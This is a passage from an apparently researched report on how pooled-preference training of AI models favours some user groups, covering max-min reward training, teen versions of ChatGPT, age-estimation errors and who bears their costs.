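The method first sorts raters into groups without using group labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward.

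The need for this grows as a group gets smaller or more distinctive. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the distance between the pooled reward model's parameters and a group's own is at least:

ε × (1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of raters, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is the upper limit on the size of the features the reward model uses. If two groups have equally distinctive preferences, this minimum is about 1.7 times as large for a group with 15% of the raters as for a group with 51% (0.85/0.49).

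Their experiments show the same pattern. With two simulated groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 70% of the time. Its accuracy for that group fell to 49% when the other group was twice as large and 42% when it was ten times as large. In another test, policies trained on ratings split ten to one between the groups beat the starting model in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's taste and 45% of those judged by the minority's. A max-min policy won 57.5% and 60%, respectively. The simulated raters had clear-cut tastes, and GPT-4 served as both the raters and the final judge, so real groups would probably be harder to identify and satisfy.

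Max-min training does not help the children in the running example if the assistant must give everyone the same fixed answer. Children get 0.2 from either the long answer or the brief one, and no group gets less. Hints would give experts only 0.1, so the rule rejects them and the children stay at 0.2.

The method also allows a policy to vary its answers at random. Without the KL penalty, the best mixture gives the long answer 23% of the time, the brief one 41% and hints 36%. Every group then gets 0.451. The children do much better than before, but the experts get less than the 0.9 that brief answers would give them, and the average drops from 0.591 to 0.451. Most of the hints go to adults who don't want them, while children get one only about a third of the time. Identifying the children would give them 0.9 without making anyone else worse off.

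The rule can protect only groups that appear in the data. If no children rate answers, the best mixture for the two adult groups is half long and half brief answers, which is worth 0.55 to each group. It contains no hints, so the children get 0.2 again. The rule could also fail to protect children if developers look for too few groups. Chakraborty and colleagues looked for two in their larger experiments because their data was built from two groups. With that setting, the children here would have to share a reward model with adults.

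### Rules and products for minors

Providers have begun to treat minors separately. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a version for users aged 13 to 17. Users get this version automatically if they give an age in that range or if the system estimates that they are under 18. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the teen version is a set of prompts, settings and filters, not a separate model. Most of what the model learned from ratings can therefore apply to both teenagers and adults, even though it behaves differently for each group.

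Much of the difference concerns how much help to give. When a teenager asks for a quick answer, ChatGPT may offer steps and questions instead. If it detects that the teenager is trying to take a shortcut on homework, it can suggest Study Mode, which uses guiding questions and checks understanding. Teenagers or their parents can set hours when this mode is on by default. OpenAI's principles for users under 18 also bar the model from using romantic language or encouraging emotional dependence. These restrictions matter for a model trained on adult ratings, because such training made the PRISM-X models more likely to act as companions.

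OpenAI says that teachers, scientists and teaching experts helped build Study Mode, and that developmental science informed its principles. Children's ratings did not determine these rules. This is close to how a school would decide, and it puts adults' judgments about what is good for teenagers ahead of what teenagers ask for. The learning trials give some support for guiding students rather than freely giving them answers, but the results vary enough that the policy could be wrong for many individual students.

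Teenagers' own views are mixed. In another survey, Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking*, 66% of teenagers who use AI said it helps them understand schoolwork, but 39% felt they missed out on learning when they used it to complete assignments.

In its October 2026 tests, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute found that teenagers could easily avoid the restrictions. A button labelled "Show me the answer" skipped the tutoring, and deleting a short prefix from the message box turned off Study Mode, even during hours a parent had set. The default may still help students who wouldn't think to ask for guidance, but in practice teenagers who want a direct answer can still override it.

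Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. A ban prevents outright answers in class, but also guided hints. Children can still use an assistant at home, and the ban doesn't change the model's default behavior there.

An age rule also has to allow for different tasks. In the 2026 census, 57% of AI users had used AI for information or advice about their health or body. A child who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs a clear answer, and a guided exercise could be dangerous. The rule should apply only when the user is young and the task is homework, as OpenAI's homework reminders are meant to do.

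### Who pays when the assistant guesses wrong

To treat children differently, the assistant has to identify which users are children. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as what they discuss, when they use ChatGPT and how long they have had an account. It acknowledges that some estimates are wrong but gives no error rate.

The running example shows what such mistakes can cost. Suppose the assistant gives hints to everyone it takes for a child and brief answers to everyone else. It misses a share m of the children and mistakes a share f of adults for children. The average value is then:

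0.696 − 0.105m − 0.374f

Separate treatment beats brief answers for everyone if the assistant identifies every child and mistakes fewer than 28% of adults for children. If it misses 20% of children and misclassifies 5% of adults, the average is 0.656, still well above 0.591. About a quarter of the people receiving hints would then be adults, because adults far outnumber children.

A casual user who gets hints instead of the brief answer loses 0.2, while an expert loses 0.8. If the system misjudges both groups equally often, experts bear nearly three quarters of the adults' loss, although they are only 40% of adults. A child the system fails to identify loses 0.7 and may never know that a more suitable version exists.

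TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that ChatGPT has wrongly placed adults in teen mode. They can correct the mistake by proving their age to an outside company, Persona, but they have to give up some privacy to do it. Persona asks for a live selfie or government identification, and in Italy it may ask for both. OpenAI says it doesn't receive the image or the document and that Persona deletes them within seven days. Adults who lack identification or are unwilling to share it may still have to accept the teenage version.

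When ChatGPT mistakes a teenager for an adult, it depends on the teenager to report the error. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that teenagers who lose the protections too soon can say that they are under 18 and start an age check, but those who want unrestricted answers have little reason to do so. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after its testers said in conversation that they were 13 and tested repeatedly over many days. Test accounts may not behave like real teenagers' accounts, so this finding doesn't give a general error rate.

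An assistant that guesses users' expertise will also make mistakes. Age is a poor proxy for expertise, since a 16-year-old who has programmed for years may want an expert's brief answer. Wording can mislead too, because a child who pastes in a textbook problem could look like an expert, as the novices in the exam study did. Asking users about their expertise is usually better than more elaborate detection, because they can correct a wrong guess in one sentence, without showing identification.

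### What each group can expect

Casual users probably have the most influence over the length of the default answer. Good evidence shows that raters have favoured longer answers and that pooled training amplifies such preferences, but the claim that casual users share those raters' tastes is an inference. HelpSteer2's raters lacked coding expertise, so they resembled casual users more than programmers, but unlike casual users, they were paid to read answers to other people's requests. Casual users could lose this advantage if developers relied more on feedback from frequent users.

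Experts' preferences are less likely to determine the default, but experts can still get much of what they want. Their requests were missing from at least one influential dataset, and filtering for agreement reduces any minority's share of the labels. Both points are documented, but how much they have changed the behaviour of commercial assistants is unknown because companies also train on ratings they don't publish. Experts can ask for brevity or change an agent's permissions, and experienced users do the latter in the Claude Code logs. The default therefore matters less to them than to people who don't know the settings exist.

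The evidence suggests that adults' preferences win over children's. A model that doesn't treat children separately gives them a default learned from adult ratings. One that does gives them the help that providers, parents and schools think is good for them, though children can override this by pressing the button that shows the answer. So far, we can only infer whether separate treatment serves children better than the adult default, because the learning trials mostly studied older students, and children's votes alone couldn't settle the question.
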